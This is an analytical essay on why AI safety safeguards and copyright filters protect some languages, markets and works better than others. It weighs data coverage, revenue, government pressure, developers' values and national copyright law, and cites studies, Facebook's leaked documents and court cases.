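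Testers are scarcest for the most dangerous subjects. Testing whether a model will help with biological weapons requires people who know both the biology and the language. Export controls can limit who may see the prompts, and a developer can't safely send them to an ordinary translation agency. For Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, which has about 170,000 speakers, there may be no suitable tester.

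### Tokenisation and translation

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from character sequences common in their training text. A common English word such as "poison" usually gets its own token, while the Burmese word may break into many fragments that also occur in unrelated words. The model then has to work out the word's meaning from these fragments, though it was trained on few examples of how they combine. Researchers measure this fragmentation with fertility, the average number of tokens per word.

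Shah and colleagues tested whether high fertility goes with weaker safety. They gave six models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, a user's opinion or harmful premise and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing. They then recorded which reply each model assigned a higher probability. All six preferred the agreeing reply more often in five languages almost absent from instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced languages. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, an Indian model, and was about as large for dangerous subjects as for trivial ones.

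Fertility predicted these failures but may not have caused them. A language with little text gets both a poor vocabulary and few safety examples, so their effects are hard to separate. Fertility is also inflated in the languages where the models did worst. Shah and colleagues count whatever stands between two spaces as one word, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not put a space between every word, so a whole phrase can count as one.

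Translation causes a different kind of error, because a test translated from English contains only the harms that its English-speaking authors thought of. For example, before and during the genocide of 1994, Rwandan propagandists called Tutsi people *inyenzi*, the Kinyarwanda word for cockroaches. In an English test set, cockroaches are likely to appear only in harmless questions about pest control, if at all. The translated test therefore contains no request for a leaflet telling villagers to get rid of the *inyenzi* next door, and a model that would write one can still get full marks. A filter that translates prompts into English first would turn this into a request for a leaflet about insects. Blocking the word would be no better, because it would also block questions about actual cockroaches.

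A tester in San Francisco can also miss dangers specific to another region, because they would not know to ask about them. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people.

Even so, in another study from the same review, translating a text into English and then classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. Translation loses some harmful meanings, but a filter with little training in the language misses more. Cultural wording may also matter less than the *inyenzi* example suggests, at least in small models. Oppong and colleagues compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that native speakers had rewritten in local terms. The literal versions also usually failed to trigger the model's English refusal signal, and the rewriting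 made this problem worse in some cases and slightly better in others.

### What a model can draw and what a filter can recognise

With images, data coverage affects the generator and the filter differently. An image generator learns characters from captioned pictures, so if enough fans post drawings of a character, the model learns to draw it even if nobody at the developer has heard of it. Those drawings don't improve a filter that works from a list of names, because somebody has to add the name. A classifier trained to spot particular characters needs labelled pictures of each one.

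So a model can learn to draw a character just by training on a large collection of web images, while blocking that character takes deliberate work. *Upin & Ipin*, a Malaysian cartoon about twin boys, is hugely popular in Malaysia and Indonesia. A model could learn to draw the twins from the many images of them online, but someone using American film and television catalogues to compile a list of characters to block could easily leave them out. A character from a forgotten comic isn't on the list either, but it hardly needs to be, because the model has never learned to draw it. If this is right, the least protected works are foreign ones that are famous enough for a model to have learned them but unfamiliar to whoever compiles the list.

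Even a catalogue that includes a series may omit its characters' original names. The American edition of the Japanese series *Detective Conan* was titled *Case Closed* and renamed the heroine, Ran Mori, as Rachel Moore. A blocklist copied from an American catalogue would block requests for Rachel Moore but not for Ran Mori, the name readers in Japan use.

A developer can close part of this gap by using a general model that processes both images and text as its output filter. The model may recognise Ran for the same reason that the generator can draw her. To block the picture, though, the filter also needs information about who owns the character and whether they object. The developer must either supply that information in a list or rely on the model to infer who owns what, and that inference depends on how much text about the owner the model was trained on.

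Researchers could test this explanation by choosing several hundred characters from different countries and checking which ones an open model without filters can draw recognisably. They would then request the same characters from a commercial product. If data coverage decides who is protected, the product should refuse to draw characters listed in English-language catalogues but draw the others, even where the open model draws both equally well. The test is imperfect because the commercial model's training data may differ from the open model's.

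Data coverage is a weak explanation for the most famous characters. Pikachu and Goku are well covered in English-language catalogues, and a team building a filter for cartoon characters would almost certainly have heard of Pikachu. If a product draws them on request, it is more likely that the developer was willing to allow it or was waiting for the owner to object. Data coverage is much more plausible for the Malaysian series *Upin & Ipin*.

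### Whether coverage is only a spending decision

Critics can object that data coverage explains how protection becomes unequal but not why. Data is scarce in Yoruba because nobody has paid for it. A developer with billions of dollars could hire Yoruba speakers to write refusals, train a filter and test the result. If it does this for Korean and not for Yoruba, the real cause is whatever made Korean worth the money, which might be lawsuits, customers or a government.

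There is good evidence that labs can improve a language's coverage by investing in it. Korean and Arabic both have smaller shares of Common Crawl than Czech or Indonesian, but Burkert and colleagues put them in the top group of languages because the leading labs invest in them specifically. They note that some labs exclude a low-resource language's data entirely while others make a special effort to improve it. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 3 12B did about as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, as in the high-resource one. Shah and colleagues credit multilingual training aimed at those languages. Both models did much worse in languages outside both groups, such as Khmer and Lao.

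Coverage isn't always expensive, either. Lemofouet and colleagues describe ConsistentGuard, a multilingual filter that beat larger classifiers after being trained on 1,000 examples. A government agency in Singapore recruited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to test models for stereotypes in regional languages, and they found over 1,000 examples. A large developer could afford many projects of either kind.

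Defenders of the data explanation can accept most of this. No developer can cover 7,000 languages in depth, and the Frontier Model Forum proposes sorting them into tiers by criteria including number of speakers, available data and the presence of people likely to misuse a model. Somebody has to choose the tiers, and a company that ranks Yoruba below Korean has made a decision. But companies that reuse other people's datasets and filters have probably often never considered Yoruba at all. More spending also takes a long time to help when the shortage is of people, such as weapons experts who speak Dzongkha.

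The data explanation also predicts, as the spending explanation alone does not, that a model short of data will both answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Yoruba. No developer would pay for a model to refuse harmless requests, but these refusals make sense if the developer spent too little for the model to learn to tell the two kinds of request apart. In that case both explanations are correct, because low spending left the model short of data and the shortage caused the errors.

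Comparing Tamil with Basque could help show whether the amount of text or spending decides how safe models are in a language. Each language makes up 0.049% of Common Crawl's pages, but Tamil is a much larger market, with 85 million speakers to Basque's 750,000. If the amount of text decided everything, models should be about equally safe in both, allowing for the differences in script and for Tamil pages that the crawl mislabels, whereas if spending decides, they should be safer in Tamil. MLCommons has already chosen Tamil as one of the next five languages for its safety benchmark, but not Basque.

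## The case for markets, governments and developers' values, and where the three explanations part

If developers do look after Tamil better than Basque, the most likely reason is that more of their customers speak Tamil. Companies will look after a market they want to sell in without being sued. Governments can also influence them without a lawsuit, by threatening to block the service. The people who write content policies have their own moral views too, which may shape what they protect.

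### Safety spending and revenue

Social media companies faced this problem before AI developers. They needed moderators and classifiers for each language, and had to decide how many to pay for. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked internal documents that showed how Facebook had decided. The figures in them are now at least five years old, describe one company, and concern users' posts rather than a model's answers.

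According to an internal summary from 2020, 84% of Facebook's efforts against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the "Rest of World", which included India, France and Italy, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. TIME reported that in another document, the United States received 87% of the budget for time spent classifying misinformation, although North Americans made up only 10% of daily users. On those figures, Facebook spent roughly 60 times as much per user on this work in North America as elsewhere. Facebook responded that the figures left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

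Revenue explains only part of this. The United States and Canada brought in a little under half of Facebook's revenue in 2020 but received 87% of the budget. France and Italy are rich advertising markets, yet they had to share the rest. The United States held a presidential election that year, and Congress had been questioning Facebook about the previous one since 2017, so political pressure at home probably explains some of the difference.

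Facebook also sorted countries into tiers using secret criteria. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, the United States and countries at high risk of political violence received translated rules, classifiers for hate speech in their official languages, and teams that could respond quickly to incitement. The top tier included Brazil, India and the United States, according to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’*. Facebook didn't earn much per user in Brazil or India, which counts against an explanation based on revenue alone.

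Although Facebook placed India in its top tier, Indian users had less protection than Americans. The Inquirer reported that they used Facebook without guardrails common in English-speaking countries, and TIME reported that the company lacked the resources or expertise for India's 22 official languages. This evidence also supports the data explanation, because Facebook did not have the staff or classifiers it needed.

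The shortage caused errors in both directions, as with Qwen2.5-7B in Yoruba. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that Facebook flagged harmless Arabic posts from Gaza and Syria as terrorist content but missed incitement in India and Myanmar. Facebook was certainly concerned about cost. Thalen, writing for the Daily Dot, found a 2019 internal report on cost control that called hate speech "clearly the most expensive problem" in the moderation budget. Facebook defended itself by citing $13 billion in safety spending and native speakers who reviewed posts in over 70 languages.

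The large AI developers don't publish their safety spending by language, so outsiders can only look at where their revenue comes from. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. OpenAI's users and revenue are in different places. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director there, described turning them into paying subscribers as a challenge. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reported that OpenAI offered Indians a plan for under $5 a month and then gave new users a year of it free. Hindi should lag behind German if safety work follows revenue, but should be among the best-covered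 languages after English if it follows users.

Advertising could bring the two closer. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads in ChatGPT had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and opened direct ad sales in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Advertisers will pay to reach people who would never subscribe, and they don't want their products next to a hateful answer. Singh also said that OpenAI's real focus in India was Hindi and the regional languages. But he was talking about growth, and a developer can make a model fluent in Marathi without training it to refuse requests in that language.

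A difference in costs also weakens the comparison with Facebook. Facebook had to pay Burmese-speaking moderators every month, and needed more of them as people posted more. An AI developer has to write and test refusals in Burmese once, then check them again for each new model. If a thousand examples are enough to train a decent filter, as they were for ConsistentGuard, revenue from even a poor market can cover the cost. Low revenue therefore explains gaps in AI safeguards less well than it explained Facebook's shortage of moderators, at least in languages with tens of millions of speakers.

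### Governments that can close a market

A government that objects to a service can order network operators to block it, and the developer then loses all its income from that country. The government needs no registered work or injured plaintiff to do this. Regulators' fines are a form of legal exposure, but closing a market is a separate kind of pressure because it can cost a developer far more than any fine, within days and before any court has ruled.

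At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI geoblocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check, explained more about its use of personal data in training, and gave Europeans a form to object to that use. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 over sexualised images.

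How well government pressure works depends on how much the developer wants to operate in the country. If Bhutan blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose very little. Mainland China is an enormous market, but OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, so the Chinese government can't use the threat of blocking it as leverage. A small country can still succeed if its demand is easy to meet, and the developer might agree just to avoid bad publicity.

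Some government rules also affect users in other countries. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. They also forbid social scoring and predicting from profiling alone who will commit crimes. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans largely the same practices, with the same exception. OpenAI does not mention the EU in the policies, but its list of changes includes an update "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 took effect. The policies apply worldwide, so an employer in Texas may not use ChatGPT to monitor its staff's moods, apparently because of a European law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, in which a company follows the rules of the strictest large market everywhere because that is cheaper than keeping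 several versions.

China's rules for its own developers are much more specific about content. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The Measures also require providers to respect intellectual property, and make no distinction between Chinese and foreign works. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of the listed test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, which include questions about China's political system and history. The Measures do not cover services unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer may run a looser version abroad.

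Government pressure protects what the government cares about. A ministry might complain within hours about an insult to the president but never ask how a chatbot answers suicidal teenagers in a minority language. Government pressure is therefore a good explanation for political refusals but a poor one for most of the language gap.

### What the written policies assume

In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to operate within the law, including local law where OpenAI deploys a local version, unless that would cross one of a set of red lines, such as helping with persecution or mass surveillance. If a law requires the assistant to leave something out, it must tell the user in each answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI says it follows local law for the sake of "universal access to AI", and elsewhere lists protecting its "license to operate" as a goal. In both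 statements, it comes close to admitting that governments can shut it out. OpenAI's release notes for the two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, list no change to these rules.

Local custom counts for less than local law. Under OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation can change the language or tone of an answer but not its substance or the balance of facts. OpenAI was then testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that included the Estonian curriculum. A Thai version could omit insults to the king, which are illegal in Thailand, and tell the user about the omission. If most people in a country find something offensive but no law bans it, the assistant can only put it more gently. This favours majorities with a state of their own over religious or ethnic minorities, who often cannot get a law passed.

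The Model Spec also has a rule that giving forbidden content "in another language" counts the same as giving it directly. A model that refused a request in English but complied in Yoruba would be breaking OpenAI's rules, so the values in the document cannot explain a cross-lingual safety gap. They are more useful for explaining which requests OpenAI treats as harmful.

Many of those choices are moral ones. The only content the Model Spec prohibits in every circumstance is sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI says it kept the category narrow "to maximize freedom for our users". Erotica and gore are allowed in some contexts. The assistant should by default take no side on whether euthanasia should be legal, but it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI concedes that this principle may be controversial, since the assistant may stay neutral on subjects that some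 people find immoral or offensive. In its article on the Model Spec, OpenAI says it does not want to end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It can't entirely avoid doing so, because somebody has to decide which moral questions the assistant treats as open.

The worked examples lean towards American life. They include affirmative action, average scores on the SAT (the US college entrance test), estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the American suicide hotline, although others involve Indian voters and the mayor of Toronto. About 1,000 outsiders reviewed proposed rules in OpenAI's pilot studies, but the company acknowledged that the results did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

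A rule can also favour some cultures through the kind of ownership it assumes. The Model Spec tells the assistant to respect creators and their intellectual property, and the Usage policies mention the subject only briefly, at the end of an item about hacking. These rules fit Goku, who has an author and a publisher, better than they fit the mola, the layered textile designs of the Guna people of Panama. A Panamanian law of 2000 gives indigenous peoples collective rights in such designs, but ordinary copyright usually requires an individual author and eventually expires. A developer with this ordinary view of intellectual property could follow its own rule conscientiously and still let anyone generate a mola.

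Other developers combine universal rules with a general reference to the law or to diversity. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to act in ways that people from many traditions could accept, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The constitution also has a short list of hard constraints that no user or customer can lift. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids uses that break applicable law or infringe intellectual property, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Neither document ranks countries, and of the rules discussed here, only China's Interim Measures openly put one state's values first.

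Policy documents are weak evidence of what a developer values, because a company also writes them for regulators, journalists and customers. Better evidence would be a rule that costs the developer money and that no court or government requires. OpenAI's worldwide ban on using its services for real-money gambling seems to be such a rule, since Britain licenses online casinos, which would presumably pay for those services. But the ban also saves OpenAI from checking who holds a licence in which country, so it may simply be the cheaper option.

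### Where the predictions differ

If revenue, governments and values count as a single explanation, it can fit nearly any result. Revenue would explain why a developer protects a rich market, values would explain why it protects a poor one, and government pressure would explain either if a minister had complained first. The table below therefore separates the three and lists them alongside legal exposure and data coverage. Each column is written as if the named cause were the only one.

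| Question | Legal exposure | Data coverage | Revenue | State pressure | Developers' values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does protection rise after a legal threat when nobody has added data? | Yes, for whoever made the threat | No | No | No, unless a government joins in | No |
| Does it rise after somebody adds data when there is no threat? | No | Yes | Yes, in markets that pay | No | Yes, for harms the rules already cover |
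| Is strong law on paper enough without costly remedies? | No | No | No | Only if the government would block the service | Yes, if the developer obeys the law on principle |
| Do gaps remain in rich markets with abundant data? | Yes, where suing pays little | No | No | Yes, where the government has asked for nothing | Yes, where local norms differ from the developer's |
| Does protection stop at the border? | Seldom, if the victim can sue where the developer is based | No, it follows the language or the work | Seldom, since one filter serves many countries | Yes | No |

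The question about legal threats is the hardest to test. Lawyers' letters are usually private, so a change that looks spontaneous may have followed a threat. A developer that adds a studio's characters to a blocklist has also technically improved its data coverage. Timing can help separate the two explanations. If a product starts refusing a character within days of a threat, the developer probably could have blocked it earlier but had no reason to. If the change takes months, the developer may have been collecting and labelling pictures.

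Adding data without a threat is easier to study because researchers can train an open model on refusals in Hausa themselves and measure whether it gets safer. A positive result would show that data is enough to close the gap, but not why the developer had never added any.

Countries with strong laws but weak remedies can help distinguish developers that respond to legal exposure from those that sincerely want to obey the law. Suppose a country's copyright act clearly forbids a certain kind of picture, but its courts award only the price of a licence. A developer that obeys the law on principle would block the picture, while one that follows the expected-cost rule would not.

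Japan is an obvious test case because it has ample web text for training and many people who can afford a subscription. If models protect Japanese users or Japanese works much worse than American ones, neither missing data nor low revenue is a good explanation. Yoruba is a much less informative case. Its speakers have little web text, modest spending power and few practical ways to sue a Californian company, so every explanation except developers' values predicts weak protection for them.

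### Combinations

Most of these causes can work together, often in sequence. If a studio threatens to sue, the developer might pay people to label thousands of pictures of the studio's characters, which makes the filter better at recognising them. Tests a year later would show that protection closely follows data coverage, but the developer collected that data because of the threat. Customers can also influence which data a developer collects. If ad sales in India lead OpenAI to pay for Hindi safety tests, the data from those tests will make its models safer in Hindi.

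A developer that is under pressure but has little data can respond only crudely. Suppose that Bhutan's government demanded that a chatbot stop giving dangerous answers in Dzongkha. Without people who could write examples and check the results, the developer would find it easiest to refuse nearly everything in Dzongkha or stop supporting the language. So if a chatbot starts refusing far more harmless requests just after a threat, that suggests the developer was pushed to act before it had enough data to do so well. The complaints about Sora 2's new guardrails fit this pattern, although a developer with good data might also have set its filters too strictly in a hurry.

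Governments can supply data as well as make threats. Icelandic speakers are too few to matter much as customers, but in 2023 Iceland's government worked with OpenAI on GPT-4, and about 40 volunteers helped train the model in Icelandic. The project aimed to improve fluency, not safety, but a government that wanted better refusals in its language could offer the same kind of help.

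## Whether protection follows copyright law

Sora 2 accepted "Dragon Ball" but not "Snow White", possibly because Japan has one of the world's most permissive laws on AI training. If models protect works best where the law is strictest, British and Indian works should be the safest from imitation and Japanese works among the least safe, because neither Britain nor India has an exception for commercial training.

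This prediction is wrong because the law that applies is that of the place where the copying happens, not that of the owner's country. Under the Berne Convention, each member country gives foreign works the same protection as its own. When a user in California generates Goku on a Californian server, American law applies, and apart from the advantages of registration it protects Goku as much as Snow White. Japan's rule on training gives OpenAI no defence there, though it matters to a developer that trains its models in Japan.

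The table compares six legal systems by what they allow on their own territory.

| | May a developer copy works for training? | Who is liable for infringing outputs? | Remedies | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unsettled; depends on fair use | The user, and the developer if it copies directly or intentionally promotes infringement | Injunction, actual damages and profits; statutory damages and legal fees if the owner registered in time | Yes, if the developer has enough connection with the country |
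| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably prejudices the owner | The user, and the developer if its product often infringes | Injunction and compensation; criminal penalties; no statutory damages | Only for acts in Japan; the Principles Code covers foreign firms but has no penalties |
| European Union | Yes, with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out | National courts decide; in Munich, the developer | Injunction and compensation; the loser usually pays costs; fines under the AI Act | Yes, for outputs in the EU and for AI Act duties |
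| United Kingdom | Only for non-commercial research | Whoever copies or authorises copying | Injunction, compensation or profits, extra damages for flagrant infringement; the loser usually pays costs | Not for training abroad |
| China | No express exception | The user, and a platform that fails to take reasonable care | Injunction; statutory damages up to 5 million yuan; punitive damages | Yes, for services to the public in mainland China |
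| India | No express exception | Unsettled | Injunction, compensation or profits; criminal penalties | Disputed in court |

The six systems differ most on training and much less on outputs. In all of them, a recognisable picture of a copyrighted character normally needs the owner's permission, with exceptions such as parody or criticism. Content policies mostly govern outputs, so the wording of the statutes can't explain much of the difference in how Goku and Snow White are protected.

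### Fair use in the United States

American law has no rule written for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence under which a judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it makes something new; the nature of the copied work; how much the defendant copied; and the effect on the market for the work.

Two days after Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors. Chhabria thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books, but he found that these authors had brought no real evidence of that. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). The U.S. Copyright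 Office had concluded a month earlier that some training would be fair use and some would not.

The first appeals court ruling on AI training concerned an older kind of system. Ross Intelligence's search tool answered lawyers' questions with relevant passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters sells through its Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory, Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. The court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that using them to build a competitor to Westlaw was not fair use, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*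 (2026). Ross had already closed in 2021, citing the cost of being sued, five years before the appeals court decided whether its product was legal.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. The trial judge wrote that "only non-generative AI is before me today", as quoted by the law firm FKKS. The appeal judges made the same point, but copyright lawyers expect the parties in pending cases to test the judges' reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling also threatens chatbots and image generators. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania but not those in California, where most large developers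 are based. The question was still open in early November, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

Although the law is unsettled, fair use gives developers an indirect reason to filter outputs. In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent that. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert could not get the model to reproduce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. If a model did output long passages, or finished pictures of Goku, its developer would find it harder to argue that training had not harmed the market for the originals. A cautious developer might therefore filter outputs that copy the works of anyone who could sue over training.

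### Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act

Japan's parliament rewrote Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act in 2018, several years before image generators became popular. The article lets anyone use a work, as far as necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or letting others enjoy them. Computing statistics over a million manga pages does not count as enjoyment in the way that reading a manga does. The article gives data analysis as an example and covers commercial developers as well as researchers. Unlike the European exception, it does not give owners a general right to opt out.

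The permission does not cover uses that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature of the work and the circumstances. In its March 2024 interpretation, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of a database sold for data analysis. A developer that copies it without paying deprives the owner of a sale. Training on an artist's pictures does not fall under this limit merely because the model can then imitate the artist's style, since copyright does not protect style.

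A developer can also lose the permission because of its purpose. If it trains an add-on model on pictures of Goku so that the model will draw Goku, it is copying partly for enjoyment, and Article 30-4 does not apply. It is less clear whether the article covers a general video generator trained on Goku along with everything else, because the developer did not single him out but does sell the resulting videos as entertainment.

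Article 30-4 does not excuse infringing outputs. A Japanese court asks whether the generated picture is similar to the original and whether it relied on it. If the work was in the training data, the agency expects courts normally to presume reliance, even when the user had never seen the work. The developer can be liable as well as the user. This is more likely if its product often infringes and less likely if it has taken steps to prevent infringement. Japanese law therefore gives developers a reason to build filters, even though it is lenient about training.

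Copyright owners have weaker remedies in Japan than registered owners have in America. A Japanese court can order an infringer to stop and to pay for the owner's loss, but the law sets no minimum sum per work. Owners with large catalogues can still claim large sums. In August 2025 the newspaper company Yomiuri sued the American AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo for about 2.2 billion yen ($15 million) over roughly 120,000 articles. An independent manga artist with three published volumes couldn't threaten a claim of comparable size.

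### The European opt-out and the AI Act

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works for data analysis if they have lawful access to them. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means in a form that software can read. Most do so with robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid.

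A rights-holder's refusal to allow copying can fail because of its format. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, the non-profit behind a large dataset of captioned images, for downloading one of his pictures in 2021. The picture agency's website had a sentence in ordinary English forbidding automated copying. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against him, partly because software of that time could not have recognised the sentence as a refusal.

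Owners also used to have to name each company's crawler separately. *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (ITmedia NEWS, 1 November 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would support a shared signal, so that one line in robots.txt refuses training by all of them. This makes opting out much easier for small owners in any country who have their own websites. However, the line covers only the site it is on, so a manga publisher can close its own site to crawlers but can't control the robots.txt file of a fan forum in Brazil that hosts the same pages.

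The AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. The duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began.

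None of these duties requires a company to block depictions of Goku. The closest commitment is in a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories promise to use reasonable technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training material, and to provide a contact point for complaints. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. The promise is not limited to European works, so a Malaysian cartoonist could benefit from it.

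Courts are deciding separately who is liable for outputs. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT repeated when users simply asked for them. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, that the exception for data analysis did not cover these copies, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

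Similar questions reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked whether training counts as copying, whether Article 4 covers it, and whether the provider is liable when a user's prompt leads to an infringing answer. The Court of Justice's answers bind courts in all member states, whereas the Munich judgment binds only the parties.

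### Britain, China and India

British law looks strict because its exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a picture agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had trained the model on the agency's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims. It held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's pictures. It found only limited trademark infringement, where Stable Diffusion had reproduced Getty's watermarks. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy. The Munich court had answered that question differently a week after her judgment.

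Getty also dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The lawsuit therefore led to a filter for the disputed prompts, even though Getty lost most of the case. A developer can respond quickly to a copyright claim, but the resulting protection can be very narrow. The same British law applied to photographers who had not sued, but they had no such filter.

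China's best-known rulings concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a website whose image generator produced pictures of him on request. It ordered the operator to stop generating them and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, to the Shanghai company that held the Chinese licence. The operator had blocked some keywords during the case, but users could still generate Ultraman images with related words, so the court ordered it to extend the filter.

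In a second case, users of a platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained add-on models to draw him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping them infringe and awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024. The judges were fairly tolerant of training and focused on what the platform did after the models were available.

The Ultraman cases suggest that lenient Japanese law does not leave Japanese characters unprotected. A Chinese court ordered a filter to protect a Japanese character because its owner had a licensee in Shanghai and the defendants were in China. The damages were trivial, although Chinese law allows statutory damages of up to 5 million yuan.

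In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access. Owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators. This could pay a Tamil songwriter who could never afford to sue, provided the central body knew who she was, but it would not give her control over whether a chatbot repeats her lyrics. OpenAI, which the news agency ANI sued in Delhi in 2024, has argued that Indian courts lack jurisdiction because it trained its models and keeps its servers abroad.

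### Japan's Principles Code

On 25 August 2026 Japan's government adopted a code on AI and intellectual property for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The code, translated into English in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, covers foreign companies whose services are available in Japan. It does not cover pure research, internal tools built on a company's own data, or systems with an extremely low risk of infringement.

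The Principles Code uses a method called comply or explain, which Japan already applies to institutional investors. A company that accepts the code follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. The three principles are:

- **Principle 1:** The company publishes an outline of its models, training data and crawlers, and of what it does to protect intellectual property. The list of protective measures includes obeying robots.txt, avoiding pirate sites, keeping training logs for a time, preventing infringing outputs as far as possible, and giving owners somewhere to complain.
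- **Principle 2:** The company answers owners who are in legal proceedings, or preparing for them, when they ask whether particular web addresses were in its training data.
- **Principle 3:** The company answers a similar question from users who have generated something and found that it resembles another person's work. The user must supply the prompt and the output, and promise not to use the answer in litigation.

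Principle 2 addresses the difficulty claimants have in finding out what a developer trained on. In America, discovery can force the developer to reveal this, whereas in Japan the copyright owner has to rely on narrower tools, such as asking the court to order the developer to produce particular documents. Without that information, the owner has difficulty proving that an output relied on their work. Toei Animation would have little trouble persuading a judge that a picture of Goku relied on Dragon Ball, but an illustrator with a few hundred followers needs to know whether the developer copied her page.

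She may still not find out, because she must supply the web addresses herself and the company only has to check information it can easily access. Under a footnote, she cannot ask more generally whether her pictures were in the data. If the developer took them from a site that had reposted them without her knowledge, she will ask about the wrong address and the company will truthfully answer no.

The code has no penalties. According to the Cabinet Office, it is not legally binding and does not require companies to disclose trade secrets or security information. Officials publish a list of companies that have filed, with links to their disclosures, but do not review the filings or answer questions from third parties. The code also discourages people from immediately criticising a company just because it has left some items out. If a company has no system for answering requests under principle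 2, it must at least explain when it expects to have one or why answering is technically impossible.

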